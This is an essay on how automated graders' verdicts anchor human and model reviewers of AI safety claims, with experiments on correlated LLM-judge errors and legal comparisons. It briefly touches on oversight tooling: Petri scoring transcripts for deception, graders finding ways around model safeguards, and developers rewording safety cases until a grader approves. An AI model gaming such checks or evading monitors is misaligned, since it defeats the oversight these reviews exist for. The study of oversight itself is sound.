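The third rule is the best possible combination. The likelihood-ratio rule gives the grader's verdict odds of 4 to 1 and each reviewer's opinion odds of 7 to 3. Two reviewers who outvote a third have a net weight of one opinion, which isn't enough to overrule the grader. Three who agree have combined odds of almost 13 to 1, so the board should side with them over the grader.

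The fourth row is probably closest to what happens when reviewers see a verdict. Each reviewer is right 75% of the time instead of 70%, so an organisation that tested them individually would conclude that disclosure helps. But the board can be right at most 80.8% of the time using their votes, compared with 84.7% if they had voted without seeing the verdict.

Agreement is also weaker evidence when reviewers can see the grader's verdict. The verdict is 98% likely to be right if three independent reviewers agree with it, but if they copied it, the probability stays at 80%, the same as for the grader alone. The decision-maker sees four matching opinions in both cases.

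In 1785, the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet showed that if voters are independent and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority becomes more accurate as the panel grows, and approaches certainty. Nine independent reviewers who are each right 70% of the time would reach the right majority verdict 90% of the time.

Condorcet's theorem also implies that a larger panel does worse if each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. When the grader in the example is wrong, a reviewer who copies it half the time is right only 35% of the time. A majority of three such reviewers is right on 28% of those claims, and a majority of nine on 17%. This can happen in practice, since the radiologists in the earlier mammography experiment were usually wrong when the suggestion was wrong.

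### When following the verdict is reasonable for each reviewer

People who decide one after another can sensibly ignore their own evidence, so reviewers can do this without being lazy or biased. Economists call this an information cascade. Abhijit Banerjee described it in 1992, and Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch did so separately the same year.

In the example, the grader's verdict favors "unsupported" by 4 to 1 and the first reviewer's own reading favors "supported" by 7 to 3, so she should put the probability that the claim is false at 63%. If she has to choose a label, she will write "unsupported" whether or not her reading agrees with the grader. The next reviewer therefore learns nothing from her vote and faces the same choice. All three write "unsupported" whatever they find in the evidence, and the board is right 80% of the time.

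Asking reviewers for probabilities would preserve the information about their own readings. The first reviewer would say 63% if her reading conflicted with the verdict and 90% if it agreed, and a board that knew how much weight she had given the grader could work out whether she had agreed. In practice, the board wouldn't know that weight, so it is simpler to have reviewers record a judgement before they see the verdict.

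*A normative theory of luck* points out that some people also go along with others because they are uncomfortable being the only one to disagree. That would distort their probabilities too.

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues tested how people's estimates change when they see those of others. They gave 144 people factual questions and let them revise their answers over five rounds. Some people saw the average of the others' answers, some saw all of the answers, and a control group saw none. Among those who saw other answers, estimates became more alike and confidence rose, but the collective estimate did not improve. The right answer often ended up near the edge of the range of estimates, which makes the range a poor guide for an outsider. For example, if a panel's estimates for the biology claim narrowed from between 20%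 and 80% to between 60% and 70%, a decision-maker might wrongly rule out 40%.

Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four datasets with 2,885 participants and found that whether social influence helps depends on how centralised it is and how the initial estimates are distributed. When every reviewer sees the same verdict, influence is about as centralised as it can be, so its effect depends heavily on whether the verdict is right.

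*Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* looks for the people who change their answers least after seeing other people's, since they may know more. A safety board could likewise look for reviewers who keep their first judgement after seeing the grader's verdict, but on a disputed claim it would have trouble telling whether they were well informed or just stubborn.

### Checking the grader against people it has influenced

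Organisations often test a grader by comparing its verdicts with human judgements. If the reviewers saw the grader's output before they judged, the check is circular, because part of the agreement comes from the grader's influence on them.

The best evidence on this comes from *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), an experiment with 410 online workers presented at the Association for Computational Linguistics. In the main part, workers read 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about health and COVID vaccination and chose from 20 labels, such as "mistrust or skepticism". Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it. One group worked unaided. Others saw labels suggested by GPT-4, either as a list, as a list marked as coming from AI, or already highlighted on the form.

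| | Without suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GPT-4's labels that at least three of five people also chose | 40% | 81% to 87% |
| Share that all five people chose | 8% | 28% to 38% |
| Average time per excerpt | 54 seconds | 66 to 79 seconds |

The suggestions did not save time. The assisted groups took longer, possibly in part because they also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were. People who saw suggestions reported more confidence in their answers and a better understanding of the task. The paper contradicts itself about confidence in a smaller replication that used conversations from Boston.

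Schroeder and colleagues then used the human labels to evaluate GPT-4 with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model adds labels that people did not choose or misses labels that they did. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against labels from people who had worked unaided and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its list of suggestions, although its answers were the same in both comparisons. Meta's Llama 3.1 scored 0.44 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its own suggestions.

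The suggestions also changed what a researcher would conclude about the conversations. Without them, people found four excerpts in which someone based a vaccine decision on data, which made data the least common personal motivation. With GPT-4's list, they found 19, and data tied for second most common.

Some of this change could be an improvement. With 20 labels, people probably overlook some that apply, and a suggestion may remind them. The workers were still paying attention, since they failed simple comprehension questions about as often with suggestions as without. But the unaided workers often disagreed with one another, so there was no answer key to show how many of the new labels were corrections. A disputed safety claim would lack one too. Specialists might be harder to influence than online workers.

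Checking a grader against reviewers who have seen its verdicts is circular and could mislead a safety board. Suppose a grader and unaided reviewers agree on 60 of 100 claims. If the reviewers see the verdicts and accept half of the 40 they would otherwise have rejected, measured agreement rises to 80. A board that treated agreement as accuracy would then give each verdict odds of 4 to 1 instead of 3 to 2. If it started at even odds, an "unsupported" verdict would lead it to put the chance that the claim is unsupported at 80% instead of 60%.

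The effect can grow over time. The University of New Hampshire paper *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* describes systems in which people correct a grader's scores and the corrections become examples in its next prompt. If people approve scores they would not have given on their own, the grader's mistakes enter its prompt as though they were human judgements.

An organisation can avoid testing the grader against judgements it may have influenced by using only those that people recorded before they saw its output. It could collect these by withholding the verdict in a random sample of cases, rather than in every case. An opinion article in Hindustan Times suggests that buyers of AI systems ask whether reviewers judged the original answers independently or had already seen a model's suggestions. Without that information, "human-reviewed" could describe either procedure.

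Unaided judgements also have problems. The University of New Hampshire page notes that people find it hard to reduce a long answer to one score and change their criteria as they grade. Its author is developing an alternative in which experts decide what information a good answer must contain and a model then searches for it. For the biology claim, reviewers could require a safety case to state the trial's main outcome, its chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and the threshold for "material" help. A grader could look for these items and people could check what it found, but they would still have to judge whether the evidence was good enough.

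### When the other reviewers are models

An organisation may try to get a second opinion more cheaply by adding graders. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven companies on judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the main test, 100 people had labelled each of the 1,000 items, and the most common label counted as right.

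The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so by the formula above the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent models. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Kohli calculated that nine independent models with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong in about one case in eleven. By the same calculation, the human annotators were equivalent to 5.8 independent annotators, so people share errors too, but less than the models do.

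More capable models don't solve this. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared panels of models that had to choose the better of two answers. One panel consisted of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, each from a different company. The table compares it with a panel of five small models that anyone can download, and with a larger panel of all eight plus three of Google's Gemini models.

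| Panel | Worth in independent models, general questions | Majority right | Worth in independent models, safety questions | Majority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small models | 2.8 | 70.5% | 2.3 | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 1.4 | 93.3% | 1.4 | 68.0% |
| All eleven models | 3.8 | 91.5% | 3.1 | 71.3% |

On the general questions, the three strong models amounted to the fewest independent votes but had the most accurate majority. The small models' errors were more independent but far more numerous, so a board shouldn't choose reviewers for their independence alone.

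On the safety questions, the strong models lost nearly all of their advantage, and the mixed panel did best. Its lead over the strong models was about three points, which could be chance with only 300 questions.

It is also unclear how many of the shared errors were real. Hossain and colleagues counted a model as wrong when it disagreed with the dataset's label. If a label is wrong, accurate models will all disagree with it and appear to share a mistake. This matters most for strong models, because they make few real errors. On safety questions, a shared "error" may also be a different but defensible judgment about which answer is better.

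Models can also influence one another directly. In many automated systems, a grader reviewing a revised answer also receives the score from an earlier round. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested this with eight models, which scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt said that the text was a revision and gave an attempt number and an earlier score. That score was a random number between 0 and 3.99, below the pass mark of 4.

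Seven of the eight models gave lower scores when they received this information. Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores fell by 0.71 points on average and its pass rate by 22 percentage points. GPT-4.1's scores fell by 0.41 points and its pass rate by 14 percentage points. The prompts differed in more than the earlier score, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the drop that score caused. The tested models are also no longer the newest.

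GPT-4.1 also corrected fewer mistakes when it saw an earlier label. Kapetanovic and colleagues gave it 222 business messages that another model had misclassified. It corrected 21.6% of them when it saw only the message and 11.3% when it also saw the wrong label and the revision details. On 219 messages that the other model had classified correctly, showing GPT-4.1 a wrong label lowered its accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%.

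When GPT-4.1 was told to ignore the earlier result, its accuracy on those 219 messages was 74.4% both with and without the wrong label. But in a separate test with one summary, its scores fell about as much with such an instruction as without it. Asking it to reason step by step made that drop larger.

If a safety board uses a second grader to check the first, it is safer to give the second grader the safety case and the evidence but not the first grader's verdict. The board can then compare the two verdicts.

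### Similar AI reviews at a large conference

Shared errors are harder to detect when each reviewer chooses privately whether to use AI. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) studied all 75,800 reviews of the 19,490 papers under review at ICLR 2026. Detection software classified 21% of the reviews as entirely AI-generated. Those reviews resembled one another across different papers slightly more than the other reviews did (0.486 against 0.467 on a scale where 1 means identical in content and wording).

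The differences were larger when the researchers generated new reviews for 60 of the papers with GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The two models' reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.88, compared with 0.81 for reviews by people. Their scores correlated at 0.49, compared with 0.14 between human reviewers of the same papers. Both models were given the same prompt, which probably made their reviews more alike than AI reviews are in general.

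It would be wrong to put 0.49 into the formula for a panel's worth, because the formula needs the correlation between errors. Two reviewers' scores can also agree because both recognised a good paper. The low correlation between people could mean that they notice different things or that their scores are noisy. Baumann and colleagues measured similarity with software that compares meaning and wording, so two reviews could count as similar even if they make different criticisms.

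Human scores predicted ICLR acceptance better than AI scores did in a test on 8,015 papers with at least one review of each kind. In a random pair of one accepted and one rejected paper, the accepted paper has the higher average human score about 82% of the time and the higher average AI score about 71% of the time. Combining all the reviews raises the rate to 88%.

Baumann and colleagues treat the gap as a practical cost of similar AI reviews, but this test measures agreement with the conference's decisions, not whether those decisions were right. The people who made the decisions could see the reviews. If they discounted reviews that looked AI-generated, AI scores would predict acceptance poorly even if the scores were accurate. Part of the gap may also come from averaging different numbers of reviews. Among papers with at least two reviews of each kind, the figures were 80% for people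 and 75% for AI.

An AI review can be better than a human one and still be a poor addition to a panel. Times Higher Education reports on a study by Gary King and Steven Worthington of Harvard, not yet peer-reviewed, that compared human reviews of 124 papers with reviews by Anthropic's Claude Opus. GPT-5.5 judged the AI review better every time, and three former journal editors, given a sample of ten pairs, did so 87% of the time. But King and Worthington warn that AI reviews could make science more homogeneous. If the first AI review is excellent, a second from a similar model may find few new problems, while a weaker human reviewer might find one that both models missed.

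### Disagreements that a majority can't settle

Condorcet's theorem applies only to questions that have a right answer. If the five members of a safety board split three to two over who bears the burden of proof for a biology claim, adding members wouldn't show which side is right.

The decision-maker still needs to know that the reviewers disagree. If all five see the grader's verdict of "not supported" first and then vote for it, a choice between two standards looks like a settled finding. If the decision-maker sees the three-to-two split and the reasons on each side, they can choose a standard openly.

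A board without an answer key can use the earlier test with two opposite verdicts to estimate how much a shared verdict would distort its panel. Suppose reviewers who see "not supported" give the claim an average probability of 30%, those who see "supported" give it 50%, and estimates within each group typically vary by 10 points around the average. The choice of verdict then accounts for half of all the variation, which alone would produce a correlation of 0.5 between reviewers who see the same verdict. A board of five that found such a large effect could show the verdict to two members from the start and withhold it from the other three until they had voted. It would then have three judgements free of the grader's influence and two from people who had time to examine the grader's reasons.

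## Accountability, law and the right to know the verdict

Even if tests showed that reviewers make fewer mistakes without the grader's verdict, some people would object to hiding it. Reviewers have to answer for their judgements, and the developer under review may want to correct the grader's errors.

### Answering for a decision without seeing the verdict

Suppose a reviewer signs a statement that the biology claim is sound. The developer releases the model, and a novice uses it to cause harm. She then learns that a grader had rejected the claim and that the safety board kept this from her. Her complaint could run as follows:

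1. A person who answers for a judgement is entitled to the relevant information that the organisation has.
2. The grader's verdict is relevant.
3. The board must therefore either show her the verdict or stop holding her responsible for the outcome.

The second premise fails if she already knows everything the verdict is based on, because the verdict then adds nothing. But she can't tell whether she knows all of it without knowing how the grader reached the verdict, and she may not trust the board to decide that for her.

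A board that withholds the automated grader's verdict from a human reviewer can narrow what she is accountable for. It can ask her only what the evidence in the file supports, and hold the decision-maker, who sees the verdict, accountable for the release. This is fair if the board puts this division of responsibility in writing and doesn't later present her signature as approval of the release. If the board wants her to approve the release, it can show her the verdict before she signs.

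Another objection is that hiding the verdict is paternalistic. Philosophers usually define paternalism as interfering with a person's choices for her own good. A board that hides a verdict mainly wants to protect the public from a bad decision, so the word doesn't quite fit. But a specialist may still resent a board that manages her reactions instead of letting her weigh the information herself.

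A board that secretly hides only the grader's rejections steers its reviewers towards approval and gives them no chance to object. Hiding every verdict until reviewers have recorded a first judgement is less serious if the board tells them in advance, because the rule favours neither conclusion and they can refuse to take part.

American courts also keep relevant facts from jurors. When a defendant testifies in a federal criminal trial, the prosecution may want to use her earlier convictions to cast doubt on her truthfulness. If the crimes didn't involve dishonesty, the judge allows this only when their value as evidence outweighs the prejudice they would cause. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) reports that the committee voted 7 to 2 in May 2026 for a stricter test, which would require the value to outweigh the prejudice substantially.

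Jurors don't have to sign a reasoned opinion, though, and the judge and both sides' lawyers know what the jury isn't hearing. A safety board would have to appoint someone who knows what the reviewers aren't being shown.

Medical trials are a closer model. In a double-blind trial, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is receiving the drug. Patients agree to this before they join. In many large trials, an independent committee can see each group's results during the trial, and in an emergency a doctor can find out what a patient is taking. Forensic laboratories that use sequential unmasking also delay information under a written rule.

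A safety board could give the verdict to one person who isn't reviewing the claim. That person would break the blind if the grader had found, for example, a working way around the model's safeguards that no reviewer had mentioned. Breaking the blind would tell the reviewers that the grader had found something serious, but in an emergency they are meant to know that.

### Contesting errors and the appearance of concealment

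The developer has its own reason to want the verdict. If the grader misread a confidence interval in the biology trial, the developer's scientists could probably spot the mistake within an hour, but only if they can see the grader's reasoning. A reviewer who sees only "not supported" can't correct the mistake for them.

If harm follows a grader's rejection that was hidden from reviewers, investigators will ask who knew about it. The board can say it withheld the verdict to avoid anchoring the reviewers, but this will sound like an excuse unless it had written the rule down beforehand and kept the verdict on record. The board has a much better answer if the decision-maker saw the verdict and recorded why she disagreed.

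Hindsight can make a rejection look more damning than it was. The grader in the earlier example labels 30% of true claims "unsupported". A board that used it on 50 sound claims should expect about 15 rejections. If the model behind one of those rejected claims later caused harm for an unrelated reason, the rejection would look like an ignored warning. The record should therefore include both the verdict and how often the grader rejects claims.

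Keeping records has drawbacks for honest organisations too. A company that fears what its records might show may decide not to run a grader, so that it has no adverse verdict to explain. Requiring companies to keep verdicts would therefore work better if they also had to run the grader, or at least state publicly that they had not.

An American lawsuit over a deadly factory explosion in Houston suggests how private use of AI can come out later. Scarinci Hollenbeck's *How Expert Witness AI Use Ends Up In Discovery* (2026) describes how the manufacturer 3M hired an engineer as an expert witness in the case. When questioned before trial, he handed over about 350 pages of ChatGPT history, including a request to "show how 3M is 0% at fault". The opposing lawyer used the history at trial, and the jury put 30% of the fault on 3M in a $61.5 million verdict. It is unknown how much the chats contributed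 to the verdict.

In the other case, a federal magistrate judge in Connecticut ordered an expert's side to hand over her AI prompts because they were part of her method. The order is on hold until a district judge reviews it. Both disputes concern experts who used AI in their own work, rather than a board that hid a verdict. Still, a board would be unwise to assume its prompts and discarded verdicts will stay private.

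### What each audience needs

Most of these arguments support showing the verdict to somebody at some point, but they don't require the board to show it to everyone at the start. The table gives one arrangement that would satisfy them.

| Audience | What they need | When |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | The evidence and the rule for selecting it; later, the verdict and reasons | The evidence at the start, and the verdict between her first judgement and her final signature |
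| Decision-maker | The verdict, the grader's known error rates, and the reviewers' judgements before and after they saw it | After the reviewers have recorded their first judgements |
| Assessed developer | The criteria, the grader's factual statements, and the verdict with its reasons | The criteria before it submits its case, the factual statements before the decision, and the verdict no later than the decision |
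| Auditor | Every run of the grader, including discarded ones, with the prompts and model versions | At any time |
| Public | Whether the organisation used a grader, who ran it, the verdict and the decision-maker's response | With the decision |

The developer's row is the hardest to get right. If the developer sees the verdict only after the release decision, it can't prevent a mistaken decision. If it can query the grader early, it can reword its safety case until the grader approves, without making the model any safer. As a compromise, the board could send the developer the factual statements, such as "the interval for the typical task runs from 0.74 to 2.62", and ask for corrections while withholding the grader's conclusion.

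A decision-maker who sees a verdict of "not supported" before she reads the reviewers' opinions may find the opinions that agree with it more sensible. She can reduce this risk by reading the opinions and writing down a provisional decision before she sees the verdict.

An auditor is most useful when the evidence is too sensitive to publish, because she can check the whole record and report whether the published summary is fair.

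### When a score counts as the decision

Four legal rules deal with similar problems, but none governs a safety board's review of a claim about an AI model. They are useful only as comparisons, though the two American rules could matter if a dispute over a model reached a federal court.

*OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the EU's highest court, the CJEU, concerns a woman who was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her her credit score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the lending decisions.

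Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. SCHUFA argued, in effect, that a score is only preparation for somebody else's decision.

The court disagreed. It read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score, and no one disputed that SCHUFA calculated its scores automatically. The German court that referred the case had found that a bank almost always refuses a loan when the score is too low. The EU court therefore held that a score with a "determining role" in granting credit is itself a decision under Article 22. Article 22 forbids such decisions unless an exception applies, and the exceptions come with safeguards such as the right to have a human intervene and to challenge the result.

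The court also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not owe the borrower an explanation of the score, and the bank generally couldn't explain it because it lacked the information. A developer could face the same problem if the company that runs the grader says the board decides, and the board says it can't explain the grader.

The ruling treats only some scores as decisions. According to the law firm Michalsons, it covers those on which the third party "draws strongly". The judgment sets no percentage at which reliance becomes strong. Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, points out that the ruling depends on the factual finding about how banks behave. Michalsons adds that the case went back to the German court to decide whether a national exception allows the practice.

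A safety board's rate of agreement with an automated grader doesn't show whether the board or the grader made the decisions. Suppose the board's final decisions match the grader's verdicts in 95 of 100 cases. If 90 of its provisional decisions had matched before anyone saw the verdicts, the grader changed few of them. If only 60 had matched, the grader probably decided about a third of the cases, even though people signed the decisions. Provisional decisions made before reviewers see the verdicts can therefore serve as evidence that people made the final ones.

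Article 22 would not give a developer these rights, because it protects individuals against decisions based on their personal data, and a safety case is usually about a company's model.

### A duty to guard against automation bias

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Among other things, the overseers must be able to interpret the output, disregard or override it, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on such output automatically.

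The duty does not apply yet. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July by the European Parliament and the Council of the European Union, amended the Act to postpone it. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the change covers chapter III, sections 1 to 3, which include Article 14. The trade federation Leaseurope gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products.

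The Act's list of stand-alone high-risk uses includes judging students' work, so an automated essay marker could fall under Article 14. The list does not include judging claims about the safety of AI models. The Act separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, but Article 14 does not regulate what a reviewer of those evaluations sees.

Awareness would be a weak safeguard anyway, because the on-screen warnings in the Google DeepMind experiment did not prevent over-reliance. An organisation could satisfy this duty with warnings that work no better.

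Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. However, both people can know what the machine concluded. If the same misleading match anchors both of them, the second check adds less than it appears to.

### Opinions on the question the jury must answer

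Long before AI, American courts had to decide whether a witness may state the conclusion the jury is there to reach. Many used to exclude opinions on this "ultimate issue" because they feared jurors would simply adopt them. The Federal Rules of Evidence dropped the general ban in 1975. According to the US Code text in Justia's *Rule 704. Opinion on an Ultimate Issue*, an opinion "is not objectionable just because it embraces an ultimate issue."

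Other rules can still exclude the opinion, for example if it would not help the jury. The committee that drafted the rules gave the example of a dispute over a will. A lawyer shouldn't ask a witness whether the dead man "had capacity to make a will", because the witness may have the wrong legal test in mind. But the lawyer may ask whether the dead man understood what he owned and who his natural heirs were.

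A grader that reports "no material help" is like the witness who answers the first question, because its threshold for "material" may differ from the board's. If it instead reports a 41% chance that the effect on a typical task exceeds 1.5-fold, the board can understand the finding and decide whether 1.5-fold is material.

Rule 704 has one exception, which dates from an act of October 1984 (U.S. Government Publishing Office, *Rule 704. Opinion on Ultimate Issue*, 2010). In a criminal case, an expert on the defendant's mental state may not say whether the defendant had the state of mind that the crime or the defence requires. Congress passed the exception after psychiatrists contradicted each other about John Hinckley's sanity at his trial for shooting President Reagan, and the jury found him not guilty by reason of insanity.

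An expert may still describe a diagnosis and its usual effects, so the jury gets the evidence and much of the reasoning but not the verdict, which it can often guess. In *Diaz v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court let an expert testify that most drug couriers know they are carrying drugs, because this was not an opinion about the defendant herself. If a board removes only the last line of a grader's output, reviewers will often be able to guess the verdict too.

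Rule 704 applies to witnesses in federal trials. It doesn't restrict what a safety board shows its reviewers, and it contains nothing specific to machines.

### Machine conclusions without an expert

An expert who relies on an AI tool in federal court has to show that the tool is reliable. The law is less clear when nobody testifies as an expert. In a summary reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), law professor Jeffrey Bellin points out that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the perpetrator.

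A proposed Rule 707 was meant to fill this gap by applying the reliability standards for experts to "machine-generated" evidence. The advisory committee released it for comment in August 2025. Furman reports that most commenters found the term "machine-generated" too broad. They also disagreed about whether such evidence should ever be admissible without an expert to explain it.

In May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the rule, but it wrote a new draft limited to artificial intelligence. Under this draft, the side offering the output would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. A judge could accept other proof only in exceptional circumstances, and the other side would have to get reasonable notice.

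The draft's explanatory note tells judges to consider, among other things:

- whether someone has validated the system in circumstances similar to the case
- what records it keeps, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output
- whether bodies independent of the developer have evaluated it
- whether the opposing party has access to the system and enough information about how it works

A safety board could use this list to choose a grader, but it would struggle with the first item because a disputed safety claim has no answer key. According to the note, a machine's output may also be harder to attack than an expert's because nobody can cross-examine it. The note's proposed remedy is to tell jurors that machines make mistakes, but such warnings have worked poorly in the experiments on over-reliance.

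Rule 707 is not law and may never become law. The revised draft would need another round of public comment. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that outside experts who spoke to the committee on 15 October had trouble separating AI-generated conclusions from the ordinary use of software. On 3 November, Overley (2026) reported in *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the wider project on AI rules.

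Even if Rule 707 took effect, it would not apply to a safety board's own review. It could matter later, if someone harmed by a model sued the developer in federal court and offered a grader's earlier rejection as evidence. The developer could then demand proof that the grader was reliable, but this would be awkward if the developer had published the same grader's approvals.

### Who sees the results in AI safety testing

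AI developers already use automated graders in safety tests. In Petri, an open-source tool Anthropic released in October 2025, one model holds many test conversations with the model being tested, and another scores the transcripts for behaviour such as deception. Anthropic's September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the report published with that model, used a similar method and gave average scores. Readers can use an average to compare models, but not to contest the score for a particular conversation.

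The clearest recent examples of limits on disclosure involve human evaluators. METR filled the auditor's role in the table above when it said that the public version of Anthropic's August risk report was too mild. An outsider can evidently comment usefully on a redaction without revealing what it covers.

METR disclosed that its text on GPT-5.6 Sol went through an approval process at OpenAI. Without that disclosure, readers would not have known to ask whether the process had affected METR's conclusions. They would need the same information about an automated grader, especially when a developer's models rate the developer's own work, as in Anthropic's research index.

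A developer and an outside evaluator can most easily agree on the right to publish before anyone knows the verdict. Their contract could give the evaluator a log of every grader run and let the developer remove dangerous or commercially sensitive details. The evaluator would still be free to publish the verdict and say how much evidence the developer removed. The developer might refuse to sign, but it would have to decide without knowing whether the verdict would be favourable.
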